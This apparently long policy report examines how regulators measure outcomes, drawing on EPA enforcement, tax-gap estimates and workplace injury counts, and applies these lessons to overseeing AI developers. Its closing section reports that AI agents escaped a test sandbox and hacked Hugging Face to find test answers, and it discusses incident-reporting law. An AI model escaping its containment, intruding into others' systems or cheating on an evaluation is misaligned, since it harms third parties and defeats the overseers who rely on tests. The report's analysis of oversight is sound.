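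How the White House budget office classified this measure may have affected the programme's reputation. The office rated EPA enforcement "Results Not Demonstrated" in 2002 and 2003, then "adequate" in 2004. The EPA and the budget examiner explained the better rating differently, and neither explanation involved evidence that pollution had fallen. The EPA attributed it partly to the office's decision to start treating pounds of pollution as an outcome instead of an output. The examiner told the auditors that the main reason was the EPA's new plan to improve its measures.

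### The same gap in 2021

Sixteen years after the first audit, the EPA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency still did not track noncompliance rates across its programmes and could not connect its enforcement to changes in firms' behaviour. The EPA agreed that an improving compliance rate would be the ideal measure, but said that compliance rates were expensive to measure and that it lacked the data for most programmes. It had also stopped tracking the advice and training it offered to firms, after failing for years to work out whether they had any effect.

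In one programme the EPA set a real compliance goal, which was to halve the share of facilities in "significant noncompliance" with their wastewater permits, from a quarterly average of 20.3% in 2018 to 10.1% by late 2022. It reported 16.4% at the end of the 2020 financial year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could not tell whether the rate fell because facilities were polluting less or because the data had improved (*Clean Water Act*, 2021).

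Facilities most often appeared on the list because a discharge report was missing. Some had failed to send one. Others had sent the report to their state government, which passed it on with a code that the EPA's database rejected. Correcting the code removes a violator from the statistics without changing how much the facility pollutes. Some violations also went uncounted, because the software cannot detect a breach if the permit's limits are missing from the database, as they were for 51% of facilities in Minnesota. In Wisconsin only 5% of permits had complete discharge data, compared with 99% in Florida.

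GAO added that none of the measures measured water quality, which the law exists to protect. The EPA had made progress by moving from tracking an output to tracking an intermediate outcome, but the new figure depended as much on record-keeping as on conduct.

### The figures for 2025

EPA's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* has both an activity count and the estimated pounds, and it is worth putting them side by side.

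| Financial year | Inspections and off-site checks | Pounds of pollution and waste cut, estimated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,500 | 2,058 |
| 2021 | 10,200 | 7,864 |
| 2022 | 13,900 | 195 |
| 2023 | 13,100 | 1,214 |
| 2024 | 12,500 | 931 |
| 2025 | 14,000 | 119 |

The two years with the most inspections and checks have the fewest pounds. Cases take years, and a few very large ones dominate the totals. A single case, against US Magnesium, supplied about 90% of the pounds in 2021. The figures therefore don't show that inspections cause pollution, or that enforcement collapsed when pounds fell 87% between 2024 and 2025. Still, 2025 looks like the best of the six years if you see only the first column and the worst if you see only the second.

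The EPA stopped setting a target for pounds of pollution reduced in 2024, saying that the total depends on a few settlements that are hard to predict. That is a fair description of the problem, but the agency now has no target against which to judge its main estimate of what enforcement achieves.

Elsewhere the agency does track compliance, but one of its measures covers only the community water systems that were violating health-based drinking water standards in 2017. There were 3,508 of them, and by September 2025 only 357 were still in violation, which beat the agency's target. But EPA also states that 93% of water systems met all health-based standards, which means that roughly 3,500 of the approximately 50,000 systems did not. If the two figures use the same definition, about as many systems were in violation in 2025 as in 2017, because most of the original violators had complied at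 some point but new or relapsed violators had replaced them.

Measures of the environment itself can also mislead when they depend on paperwork. The EPA reported that 18,748 square miles of watershed had newly met standards for nutrients in 2025, up from 904 two years earlier and more than double its target of 9,000. It explained that 25 states had submitted their assessments in time for the 2025 count.

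### Two cases where officials measured the environment

The best evidence that measuring outcomes can improve enforcement comes from the clean-up of the Charles River, which runs between Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Environmental Compliance and Enforcement Measurement* (Metzenbaum, 2015) reports that the river was so dirty in 1995 that boaters who fell in were advised to get a tetanus injection. That year John DeVillars, the EPA's regional head, promised that the lower river would be fit for swimming within ten years.

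An EPA lawyer, Ken Moraff, took charge of the goal with two engineers, all working on it part-time. They soon realised they needed better data, and found it at a local charity. Its volunteers took water samples every month at 37 points along 80 miles of river, tested them for faecal bacteria and other signs of pollution, and posted the results online almost immediately.

Each month the team looked for readings that made no sense. In one case the water was dirtier downstream than upstream, and no permitted discharge between the two sampling points could explain it. EPA staff and the Boston water authority traced the pipes together and found an illegal connection sending raw sewage into a storm drain that emptied into the river. Someone then suggested lifting the manhole covers over storm drains on dry days, when the drains should be empty. The EPA asked towns along the river to do this and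 to remove any illegal connections they found.

Within five years, the river went from being safe for boating 39% of the time to 92%, and for swimming from 19% to 59%. The EPA missed its ten-year target. In 2014 it reported that the river was safe for swimming 70% of the time.

The volunteers' data were more useful than pounds of pollution in several ways. They described the water that people fell into, they arrived monthly, and each reading came from a particular place, so the team knew where to look after a bad one. Nobody can find an illegal pipe using an estimate that engineers produce at the end of a court case. The volunteers' data don't show how much of the improvement the EPA caused, however. Dry weather or separate spending on sewers could have helped, and nobody compared the Charles with a similar river that had no such campaign.

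In the second case, Massachusetts used aerial photographs to map more than 70% of its wetlands during the 1990s and early 2000s, and later compared the maps with newer photographs. It found that 850 acres had disappeared over ten years, at 3,248 separate sites. About 80% of the loss was on land for which nobody had a permit. Cynthia Giles, who ran the state's wetlands programme, realised that her staff were spending 90% of their time reviewing permit applications and doing inspections. The inspectors worked mostly from the road, so they missed the large amount of illegal filling that couldn't be seen from there.

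An annual report of permits reviewed and inspections made would have made this programme look busy and productive. The photographs showed that most of the damage was happening where the staff weren't looking, and they also helped the state win cases. By 2004 the state had concluded ten cases, imposed about $640,000 in penalties and ordered the restoration of 25 acres. But these results are also outputs, and 25 acres is only 3% of the recorded loss. They don't establish that wetland loss slowed.

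Metzenbaum held senior posts in both the EPA and the state's environment department, and personally approved the money for the first wetland maps, so she is not a neutral witness. But her detailed account of how particular readings led officials to particular pipes does support the narrower claim that the data changed what they did.

### Counting AI models and flaws

As with environmental violations, the number of flaws an institute finds in AI models depends on how much it tests, how many flaws the models have, and how good its testers are at finding them. A record count could result from a larger budget, more careless developers, or a switch to older models with weak safeguards. Testers are likely to get better every year because they can use better AI to search for flaws, so the count could keep rising even while safeguards improve.

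One campaign can also dominate the total, as livestock farms did in the EPA's 2006 count and the 62,000 vulnerabilities from a single exercise did in AISI's. An institute can make its counts easier to interpret by publishing how many hours its testers spent and how it chose the models. It can also repeat some of the same attacks, with the same effort, on each new generation of models. If those attacks succeed less often, the models have probably become harder to misuse in at least those ways.

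Flaws need separate totals by severity for the same reason that mercury and sediment do. If an institute counts all flaws together, it can raise the total most easily by collecting trivial ones.

The difference between predicted and verified benefits matters most when an institute reports repairs. In a hypothetical case, testers report 40 serious flaws and developers promise to fix 36. A retest shows that 27 of the repairs work, and 20 still work in the next model. If the institute counted repairs the way the EPA counts pounds of pollution, it would report 36 out of 40, but 20 out of 40 is closest to the actual risk. The institute should also report how many new flaws it found in the meantime, because otherwise it could work through an old list while the total number of flaws stayed the same, as appears to have happened with drinking water.

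Verification should cost less for an AI institute than for the EPA, because testers can rerun the attack that worked, with variations, and don't need to install sensors on smokestacks. The EPA's argument about cost is therefore weaker for AI institutes. However, if an institute has only voluntary access, a developer may welcome the first test and decline the second.

The nearest equivalent to sampling the Charles River would be a monthly test of what dangerous help people can get from AI. Testers could send similar requests to each widely used model through every route open to the public: the developer's own app, other companies' products built on the model, and downloadable versions. If a model refused in the developer's app but complied in another company's product, the cause of the difference would be worth tracing. This would be a weaker measure than bacteria in a river, because bacteria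 make swimmers ill, whereas most people who get a dangerous answer will never act on it.

An institute could also copy Giles and compare where its staff spend their time with where the harm occurs. If they spend nine-tenths of their hours on models that cooperative companies send in, while most recorded AI-assisted fraud and hacking relies on other models, the institute should probably move some staff to work on those. This comparison works only for harms common enough to leave a record. Nobody has yet caused a pandemic with the help of AI, so the comparison would make all time spent preventing one look wasted.

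## Compliance rates from random samples: the record of tax administration

The EPA's auditors repeatedly asked for a compliance rate, which is the share of everyone covered by a rule who obeys it. Tax authorities have estimated something close to this since the 1960s by auditing people picked at random. Random audits are unpopular, they take auditors away from suspicious cases, and their estimates are less reliable than they appear in headlines, but ordinary inspections can't replace them.

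### Why targeted inspections can't give a rate

Suppose a rule covers 10,000 firms and 1,000 of them, or 10%, break it. Inspectors follow up tips and bad records, visit 400 firms, and find violations at 160. The violation rate among the firms they visited is 40%, four times the rate among all 10,000. If they get better tips the next year, the rate they find might rise to 50% even if no firm changed its conduct.

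If the inspectors instead pick 400 firms by lottery, they should find about 40 violators, or 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share found breaking the rule and n is the number of firms inspected. With p at 0.1 and n at 400, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin takes four times as many inspections. The size of the population hardly affects the margin, provided it is much larger than the sample. For example, 400 inspections give almost the same margin for 10 million firms as for 10,000.

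Changes over time are harder to measure than levels. If 7% of a second sample of 400 break the rule, the 3-point drop from 10% has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so it could be due to chance.

### From random audits to a tax gap

The tax gap measures non-compliance in money. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, defines it in *Measuring tax gaps 2026 edition* (2026) as the difference between the tax that should in theory be paid and what is actually paid. The IMF considers random audits the most robust way to estimate the gap for personal income tax.

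The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began random audits in the 1960s with its Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which auditors examined the selected returns line by line. Its successor, the National Research Program, started with returns for 2001.

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 returns drawn at random from a million and find $300,000 of unreported tax, or $300 a return. If auditors usually detect only half of the unreported tax, the true average is $600 a return, and the total for the million returns is $600 million. People who never filed aren't in a sample of returns, so the authority estimates their tax from other records. It also adds the tax that people declared but did not pay on time, which it knows from its own accounts.

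The latest official American figures are for 2022. The IRS (2024) put the gross gap at $696 billion, made up as follows:

$63 billion (non-filing) + $539 billion (under-reporting) + $94 billion (underpayment) = $696 billion

By this estimate, taxpayers paid 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time. Late payments and enforcement reduce the gross gap to a net $606 billion. More than three-quarters of the gross gap is under-reporting, the part of the estimate that depends most on what auditors can detect.

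The 2022 figure is also a projection, made mostly by applying the rates of non-compliance that auditors found in earlier years to a later and larger economy. It would therefore barely reflect a recent change in taxpayers' honesty.

### Correcting for what auditors miss

Tax authorities multiply what their auditors find by a "non-detection multiplier" to account for what the auditors miss. HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) explains where the multipliers come from. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American auditors examined returns without seeing the information that third parties had supplied about people's income. The IRS then compared the audits with that information to see how much the auditors had missed.

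HMRC adopted the American multipliers in 2005 and was still using them in 2020. The multiplier for business owners' self-assessment returns was 1.908, so for every £100 its auditors found, HMRC added £91 based on what American auditors had missed some forty years earlier. HMRC's lower estimate used a multiplier of 1, which assumes auditors missed nothing, and its upper estimate used 3.075.

The IRS later developed a method that scales up an auditor's findings when the best auditor would have found more on similar returns. This takes a lot of data, and the IRS pooled random audits from 2008 to 2013, at about 13,000 returns a year. HMRC tried the method but gave up because each of its caseworkers had handled too few random cases. It turned instead to panels of experienced auditors, who anonymously estimated what audits miss, saw the group's average, and revised their answers over three rounds.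 The panels are cheap, but HMRC accepts that nobody could replicate the result. Neither approach reliably captures evasion that even the best auditor would miss.

### Estimates that move after publication

The UK's tax gap for 2024–25 was £59.2 billion, or 6.4% of the tax due, according to HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026). HMRC also revised its earlier estimates, as it does every year.

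| Tax year | As published in 2024 | As published in 2025 | As published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| 2023–24 | – | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| 2024–25 | – | – | 6.4% |

The estimate for 2022–23 has moved by 1.8 points in two years, more than any year-to-year change within a single edition. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) compares the last two editions. In the 2025 edition, the gap had mostly been declining since about 2020, while in the 2026 edition it had risen overall since 2017–18. HMRC's policy director then suggested that the recent trend will probably look flat once HMRC finishes improving its methods. These three accounts of the trend appeared within about a year.

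TaxWatch's *Not just vape shops* (2026) found that HMRC's estimate of small companies' unpaid corporation tax, more than £17 billion, rests on random audits of 337 businesses. HMRC puts the range at £9 billion to £23 billion. Precision depends mainly on the number of audits, though TaxWatch complains that 337 is a tiny fraction of 5.1 million small businesses. Denmark audits 350 from a population a tenth of the size and gets roughly the same precision, while Canada gets a more precise estimate because it audits 4,500.

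A sample of 337 is large enough to estimate the share of returns that are wrong. HMRC estimates that over half of small companies' returns are, with a sampling margin of about 5 percentage points. The amount of money involved is much less certain, because a few returns with very large errors can make up most of the total. An AI institute would have the same difficulty if it tried to estimate total harm from a sample containing one or two severe failures.

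ICAEW's *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026) quotes HMRC's advice to treat tax gaps as "a long-term indicator of compliance". Australia's tax office (ATO) shows the uncertainty more clearly by publishing a 95% range for the tax gap among individuals not in business. The range was 6.3% to 7.8% for 2015–16 and 5.6% to 8.3% for 2023–24. The later range contains the earlier one, so the estimates show no clear change over eight years.

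The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was due to publish its estimate of the 2023 tax gap in autumn 2025, but had still not done so by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The article also reports the economist Paul Krugman's view that the delay makes it impossible to judge the effect of the agency's staff cuts. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, points out that a 2023 figure would predate the cuts. It would still provide a baseline, without which later figures will be harder to interpret. The agency's chief executive prefers to focus on what he calls the "addressable tax gap". An agency isn't fully accountable for its main outcome measure if it can redefine it and choose when to publish it.

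### The dispute over hidden income at the top

Random audits are best at finding income that leaves records. The economist Natasha Sarin estimates that the top 1% of earners account for about a third of the US tax gap (NPR, *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?*, 2026). HMRC attributes only 6% of the UK gap to wealthy individuals, up from 5% a year earlier (Bloomberg Tax, *UK Tax Gap Tops £59 Billion, Wealthy Individuals’ Share Rises*, 2026). The two groups are defined differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the National Audit Office has warned that evasion and avoidance by Britain's rich may be much higher than HMRC thought (Ross Martin, *Small businesses account for 60% of missing taxes*).

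The disagreement is largely about income that no auditor found. Analysts who allocate it in proportion to what auditors did find attribute much of it to small businesses, while those who think rich people hide income in partnerships and foreign accounts that an ordinary audit can't untangle attribute more of it to the rich. A larger random sample would not settle this, because more audits of the same kind would miss the same kinds of income.

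New sources of information help more. HMRC drew a random sample from people whose foreign accounts other countries had reported to it, and found 16% of the sample non-compliant. After scaling up the results, HMRC's *Undisclosed foreign income in Self Assessment by UK residents, 2018 to 2019* estimated that 4% of the 3.2 million people it had traced had under-declared tax on foreign income. That estimate still leaves out accounts that nobody reported. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) tried to include the deliberately hidden economy, and estimated American tax fraud at $116 billion to $304 billion a year. The range reflects real uncertainty, but it is so wide that even a large improvement would be hard to detect.

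### Compliance yield, or credit for one's own work

HMRC has a second measure, "compliance yield", which is the revenue it believes it collected or protected through its interventions. In 2024–25 the yield was a record £48 billion. HMRC describes this as money that "would have gone unpaid without our intervention", so the figure depends on HMRC's own estimate of what taxpayers would have paid otherwise.

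The tax gap in pounds was also a record that year. Yield is the tax HMRC secured and the gap is the tax that still went unpaid, so both can grow when more people cheat. If everyone became honest, the gap would vanish and so would most of the yield. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that £107 billion would have gone unpaid without HMRC's intervention and that its work prevented 45% of the loss. This is a rough estimate, because part of any year's yield relates to tax from other years. Yield also leaves out tax that people pay correctly because they fear an audit.

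US audit revenue fell from about $10 billion in the 2024 financial year to $6.5 billion in 2025, after the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts* (2026) notes that total collections nonetheless reached a record. The record total doesn't show that compliance held up, because incomes may have grown.

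Yield is useful for managing a tax authority because it is available quickly and staff can trace it to particular cases. But it can turn into a quota, as enforcement figures did at the IRS in the 1990s. AISI's statement that developers fixed many of the flaws it reported is a kind of yield, because AISI is crediting itself with results from its own cases.

### What random checks cost

In the example of the 10,000 firms, 400 targeted inspections catch 160 violators and 400 random ones catch 40. Inspecting at random to learn the compliance rate therefore leaves 120 more violators uncaught that year and burdens 360 firms that did nothing wrong.

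Opposition to auditing people whom nobody suspected of cheating helped to end the original American programme. Its last full round covered returns for 1988. The IRS planned a much larger round for 1994 returns, but dropped it in 1995 after Congress cut its budget and critics attacked the line-by-line audits. Until results for 2001 became available, the agency had to base its estimates of individuals' under-reporting on how people had behaved in the 1980s.

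State environmental agencies resisted random inspections for similar reasons. The EPA's enforcement office sided with them in *Expanding the Use of Outcome Measurement* (2006), which rejected a single compliance rate for all environmental law because it would cost far more than it was worth. That seems right, since a rate that mixed late paperwork with mercury leaks would mean very little. The office found no sampling in the 57 state programmes it looked at, and concluded that other federal regulators had no practices it could usefully copy.

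*Overcoming Obstacles to Measuring Compliance* (2007), a report by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, identifies five federal programmes that the EPA could learn from and describes how each combined random checks with ordinary targeted work. The office did not test the programmes' statistics itself, though GAO and other reviewers had raised no objection to them.

The programme on tobacco sales is the easiest to follow. States had to list the shops that sold tobacco, draw a random sample, and send in minors, unannounced, to try to buy some. Nationally, 42% of shops sold to them in 1996, about 19% in 2000 and 10.9% in 2006. States could lose federal grant money if they missed their targets, which gave them a reason to make the tests easy. The federal agency therefore had to approve their sampling plans and monitor their inspections. Some of the fall may still reflect easier tests or incomplete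 lists of shops.

The agricultural inspection service tested its targeting by comparing the rate at which regular inspections found pests in cargo and luggage with the rate predicted from additional random inspections. The Labor Department's wage inspectors used random surveys to find violations in industries where workers rarely complain. Yearly surveys left them no time to act on the results, so they switched to surveys every five years. AI oversight bodies can't wait that long, because the models they had surveyed would be several generations old.

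### Self-certification with random checks in Massachusetts

In 1997, Massachusetts launched the Environmental Results Program, a cheaper way to cover dry cleaners, commercial printers and photo processors, which were too small and numerous for regular inspection. According to Metzenbaum, the state first identified every business in each trade and inspected a random sample to get a baseline. It then sent every business a plain-language workbook with a checklist. Each owner had to complete the checklist, certify that it was accurate, and submit a plan to correct any violation. Afterwards, inspectors visited another random sample.

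The second round of inspections showed whether compliance had changed since the baseline and how far the state could trust the forms. If 90% of owners certify that they check for leaks and inspectors find that only 70% do, the state knows roughly how much to discount the other forms.

Dry cleaners' emergency procedures improved within a year. Compliance on leak checks and on records of the solvent perchloroethylene was poor in 1997 but had risen above 60% by 2000. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. New Hampshire later tried a similar approach with hazardous waste, using summer interns to check ten practices at randomly chosen sites. A short, standard checklist allowed the use of inspectors with little experience, and would also make checks on AI systems easier to automate.

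### What to sample when there are only a dozen developers

An oversight body can randomly sample the things that frontier developers produce or promise. Sampling the developers themselves would be pointless, because there are so few that the body might as well check them all. If one of twelve changed its behaviour, the compliance rate would change by about 8 percentage points.

| Unit | What to draw from | What to check | Main difficulty |
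|---|---|---|---|
| Release | All new models and major updates, including those used only inside the company | Whether the developer finished the required tests before launch | Internal models may be missing from the list |
| Safety commitment | Every promise in developers' published policies | Evidence that the developer did what it promised | Some promises are too vague to check |
| Control | Random dates, or random requests for access to a model's files | Whether the control worked on that occasion | The developer holds the records |
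| Log | Random conversations or agent runs | Whether safeguards and monitoring worked | Privacy, and the rarity of serious failures |

The three parts of the American tax gap have rough equivalents in AI oversight. A model that a company uses internally without telling anyone resembles a tax return that was never filed. A safety report that leaves out bad results resembles under-reporting, and a promised fix that is never made resembles an unpaid tax bill. An institute that samples only the models companies submit will miss the undisclosed ones, however well it draws the sample.

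Sampling logs works well for common failures but badly for rare ones. If an auditor reads 400 conversations in which users asked for prohibited help and finds that the safeguards failed in 40, the estimated failure rate is 10% with a 3-point margin, the same as the inspectors' result. If an auditor checks 3,000 random conversations and finds no serious failure, the true rate is probably below 0.1%. For a service with 100 million conversations a month, that could still mean nearly 100,000 serious failures a month. Auditors can estimate rare failures more precisely by sampling more heavily from conversations that a filter has flagged, then weighting the results so that those conversations don't distort the overall rate. They would still need to sample some unflagged conversations to see what the filter misses.

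An institute could copy the tobacco inspections without anyone's permission. If its staff used ordinary accounts and chose products and requests at random, the monthly test of dangerous requests would produce an estimate with a margin of error, and developers couldn't prepare a special version for the inspectors. Voluntary access is again the obstacle for unreleased models and logs, because a sample is no longer random if developers can withhold the items selected.

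An institute can also borrow the agricultural service's test of its own targeting. It could spend a tenth of its testing budget on randomly chosen models and risks. If those tests found serious flaws about as often as the targeted ones, the institute would learn that its targeting was adding little.

### What developers have written and what they have done

Several groups score AI developers on their safety policies, but these scores are not compliance rates. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt. It scored twelve developers' published policies on catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that combined the best practices of all twelve would score 54%.

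Anthropic's 34% means that its written policy contains about a third, after weighting, of what the researchers think such a policy should contain. The score doesn't measure whether a developer keeps its promises, so one that scored 8% could keep more of them than one that scored 34%. Stelling and colleagues state that they assessed documents rather than conduct, and whether a process existed on paper rather than how good it was. They give the example of xAI, which had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

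The scores have a narrower use in showing which promises are firm enough for anyone to check later, because wording such as "may consider" earns less than a definite commitment. They also depend on the scorers' choices. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here (21% to 20%), while AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI, where they worked, had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. The scores also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy the researchers had assessed.

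The same study contains enough information to calculate an actual compliance rate, but for only one pledge. All twelve developers had pledged to publish a safety policy under commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues name six more companies that made the pledge but had not published a policy. So 12 of these 18 companies, or 67%, had kept the pledge.

An oversight body could extend this to other promises by listing every commitment in the published policies, drawing a random sample, and asking for evidence on each. Suppose it draws 100 and finds that developers kept 50 and broke 10, but it can't judge the other 40 because they are too vague or the developer won't provide evidence. The compliance rate is then between 50% and 90%. Dropping the 40 and reporting 83% would be misleading, because developers could raise that figure by withholding evidence of failure.

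A compliance rate based on developers' own promises also rewards those that promise little. A developer that kept eight of ten demanding promises may well be safer than one that kept both of its two easy ones, even though its rate is lower. California's law has a similar weakness. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, so developers would have reason to write vaguer frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. The oversight body should therefore publish the strength of each developer's commitments alongside the share of them it kept.

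## Counting injuries and incidents: the record of workplace safety

A developer can keep all its safety promises and still hurt people, so counting the people hurt seems to be the most direct measure an oversight body could use. Workplace safety regulators have relied on such counts for decades, and researchers have repeatedly checked them against other records and shown how much they miss.

### How an injury rate works

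A raw total of injuries makes a large employer look more dangerous than a small one. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore divides by the hours people worked:

injury rate = injuries and illnesses × 200,000 ÷ hours worked by all employees

The injury rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked. A hundred people working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks work that many hours, so the rate is roughly the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. A factory with 12 injuries in 600,000 hours has a rate of 4. A workshop with 6 injuries in 150,000 hours has a rate of 8, so injuries there are twice as frequent per hour worked.

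The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety regulator, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive have had goals of this kind. OSHA's first strategic plan under the 1993 performance Act aimed to cut injuries and illnesses by 20% in 100,000 workplaces where it had intervened. In 2000 Britain set a target to cut its rate of fatal and major injuries by 10% in ten years. These goals concern harm to people, so they are closer to end outcomes than anything the EPA's auditors found in 2005. But most of the American figures depend on employers recording injuries in a log, and many employers fail to record them.

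### Injuries missing from the count

*How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, by Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, compared the Bureau's yearly survey of employers, which produces the official injury figures, with records from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays people injured at work. The study matched the two sets of records person by person in Michigan for 1999 to 2001. It covered only people who were off work for more than seven days, because the compensation records were patchy for shorter absences. The survey implied 30,800 such cases a year. Adding the cases found only in the compensation records brought the total to 79,379, so the survey had missed 61%. Some companies that reported no injuries in the survey had injured workers in the compensation records.

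Some injuries appear in neither source. Researchers estimate their number with "capture–recapture", a method that biologists developed for counting animals:

estimated total = (cases in source A × cases in source B) ÷ cases in both

*Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (Boden and Ozonoff, 2008) applied the method to six other states. In Washington, compensation records contained 200,254 injuries that kept people off work for more than three days. The estimate from the survey was 110,312, and 104,664 injuries were in both. The compensation records therefore included 95% of the survey's injuries. If they also included 95% of all injuries, the true total was about 211,060, and the survey included only 52% of that total.

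After adjusting for differences between workers and firms, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that the survey caught from 51% of these injuries in New Mexico to 76% in West Virginia. Across the six states, it missed almost 340,000 between 1998 and 2001. The estimate assumes that an injury recorded in one source is no more likely than other injuries to be recorded in the second. That is doubtful, because the same manager may fill in both forms, and an injury that a worker never mentions will appear in neither. If the two sources are strongly linked, the survey could have caught as few as 37% of the injuries in New Mexico and missed more than 610,000 across the six states.

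These gaps also distort comparisons between states. The survey counted 55% of injuries in Washington and 76% in West Virginia. If work in the two states were equally dangerous, West Virginia's official injury rate would still be 38% higher than Washington's.

The size of the undercount is uncertain. Rosenman and colleagues put Michigan's total for all injuries and illnesses at 869,034 a year, three times the official figure, by assuming that the survey missed short absences as often as long ones. They also made a cruder comparison by company, which assumed that reports from the same firm in different databases concerned the same people, and found that the survey captured 74% of cases.

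The undercount of amputations is harder to explain away. Michigan Public (2013) reported that the official count for Michigan was 250, while Rosenman's team found more than 600. The team had expected the official system to work for an injury this obvious, according to CDC's *Work-Related Amputations*.

### Why people don't report

Boden and Ozonoff could not establish the main causes of underreporting, but they list plausible ones. The person who keeps the log may not know the rules. Workers may fear retaliation, and they lose no benefits if the log omits their injury. Employers may fear that a high rate will bring an OSHA inspection. If so, a regulator that uses reported injuries to decide which employers to inspect gives them a reason to report fewer.

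Bonuses for injury-free periods add to the pressure. If a crew of twenty shares a bonus for a month without injuries, a worker who reports a broken finger costs nineteen colleagues the bonus. The recorded rate can fall because work became safer or because workers didn't report their injuries, and the log doesn't show which. In 2012, GAO found little research on whether such schemes suppress reports, although several experts it consulted saw a link between some types of scheme and underreporting.

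People with insecure jobs have the most to lose by reporting an injury. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* matched two national registers and estimated that about 13,500 injuries appeared in neither. Under-reporting was 50% higher among precarious workers than among those with standard jobs. A firm that replaced permanent staff with temporary workers might therefore see its reported injury rate fall without preventing any injuries.

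### Deaths are easier to count, but there are too few

In 1987, a National Academy of Sciences report showed that the employer survey was missing about half of sudden deaths at work. The Bureau responded with a separate census of deaths, which combines several sources and doesn't depend on the employer knowing about the death or answering a survey. A death leaves more records than a sprained back, so a death missing from one source is likely to appear in another. Single registers can still be incomplete, which is why *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) compared four of them in Norway.

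Workplace deaths are too rare in a single region to show whether a local safety programme works. If a region averages ten deaths a year, chance alone would move the yearly total between about 4 and 17. A programme that prevented a fifth of the deaths would lower the average to eight, but nobody could detect that from a year or two of figures. The region would need figures for about 17 years before the programme started (about 170 deaths) and another 17 years afterwards for a drop of that size to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Counting doesn't work at all for AI catastrophes that have never happened.

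### What a rising count can mean

Like the EPA's count of violations, the number of reports an oversight body receives is a product of three things:

reported incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share reported

Suppose a developer's AI agents work for 1 million hours in one year and 2 million in the next. The developer reports 100 incidents in the first year and 200 in the second, but its monitoring also improves, so that it catches and reports a quarter of incidents instead of a fifth. Although reports double, the true number of incidents rises by 60%, from 500 to 800. The rate falls by 20%, from 500 to 400 per million hours. An evaluator needs the rate to judge the developer's safeguards and the total to judge the effect on the public.

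Dividing incidents by a stable denominator, such as hours worked, adjusts for exposure but not for underreporting. Estimating the share of incidents reported requires a second source that doesn't depend on the first. Britain's Health and Safety Executive surveys workers, and estimates that employers report only about half of the non-fatal injuries they are legally required to. For AI, suppose developers report 60 incidents in which an agent broke into someone else's system, victims and journalists report 40, and 10 are on both lists. Capture–recapture uses this overlap to estimate a total of 240 incidents, of which 150 are on neither list. The estimate would leave out incidents that stayed inside a developer's own network, because outsiders couldn't report them.

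Tracking serious and minor events separately also helps. People are already more likely to report serious events, so better reporting should mostly add minor ones. If minor reports triple while serious ones barely change, the increase is more likely to come from better reporting than from more events. But the Michigan amputations show that counts of serious events can also be incomplete.

Another clue is the share of incidents that outsiders found first. A developer whose monitoring improves should catch more incidents before a victim or a journalist does. If reports rise while the outsiders' share falls, the developer is probably looking harder, but if both rise, it is probably missing more incidents.

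### The law and the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

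California's frontier AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that New York and Illinois define these incidents identically, though New York sets a 72-hour deadline. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from a bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk.

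Arnold and Llerena thought it unclear whether the hack met these conditions. They object that a state often can't know whether an incident involved deception, or signals greater danger, until it has the information a report is supposed to provide. Mission Local reported that an official from the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office added that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

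The European Union's reporting duty is wider. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Such incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act's voluntary code of practice also asks providers to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days. The Hugging Face hack would fit that description much more easily than it fits California's definition.

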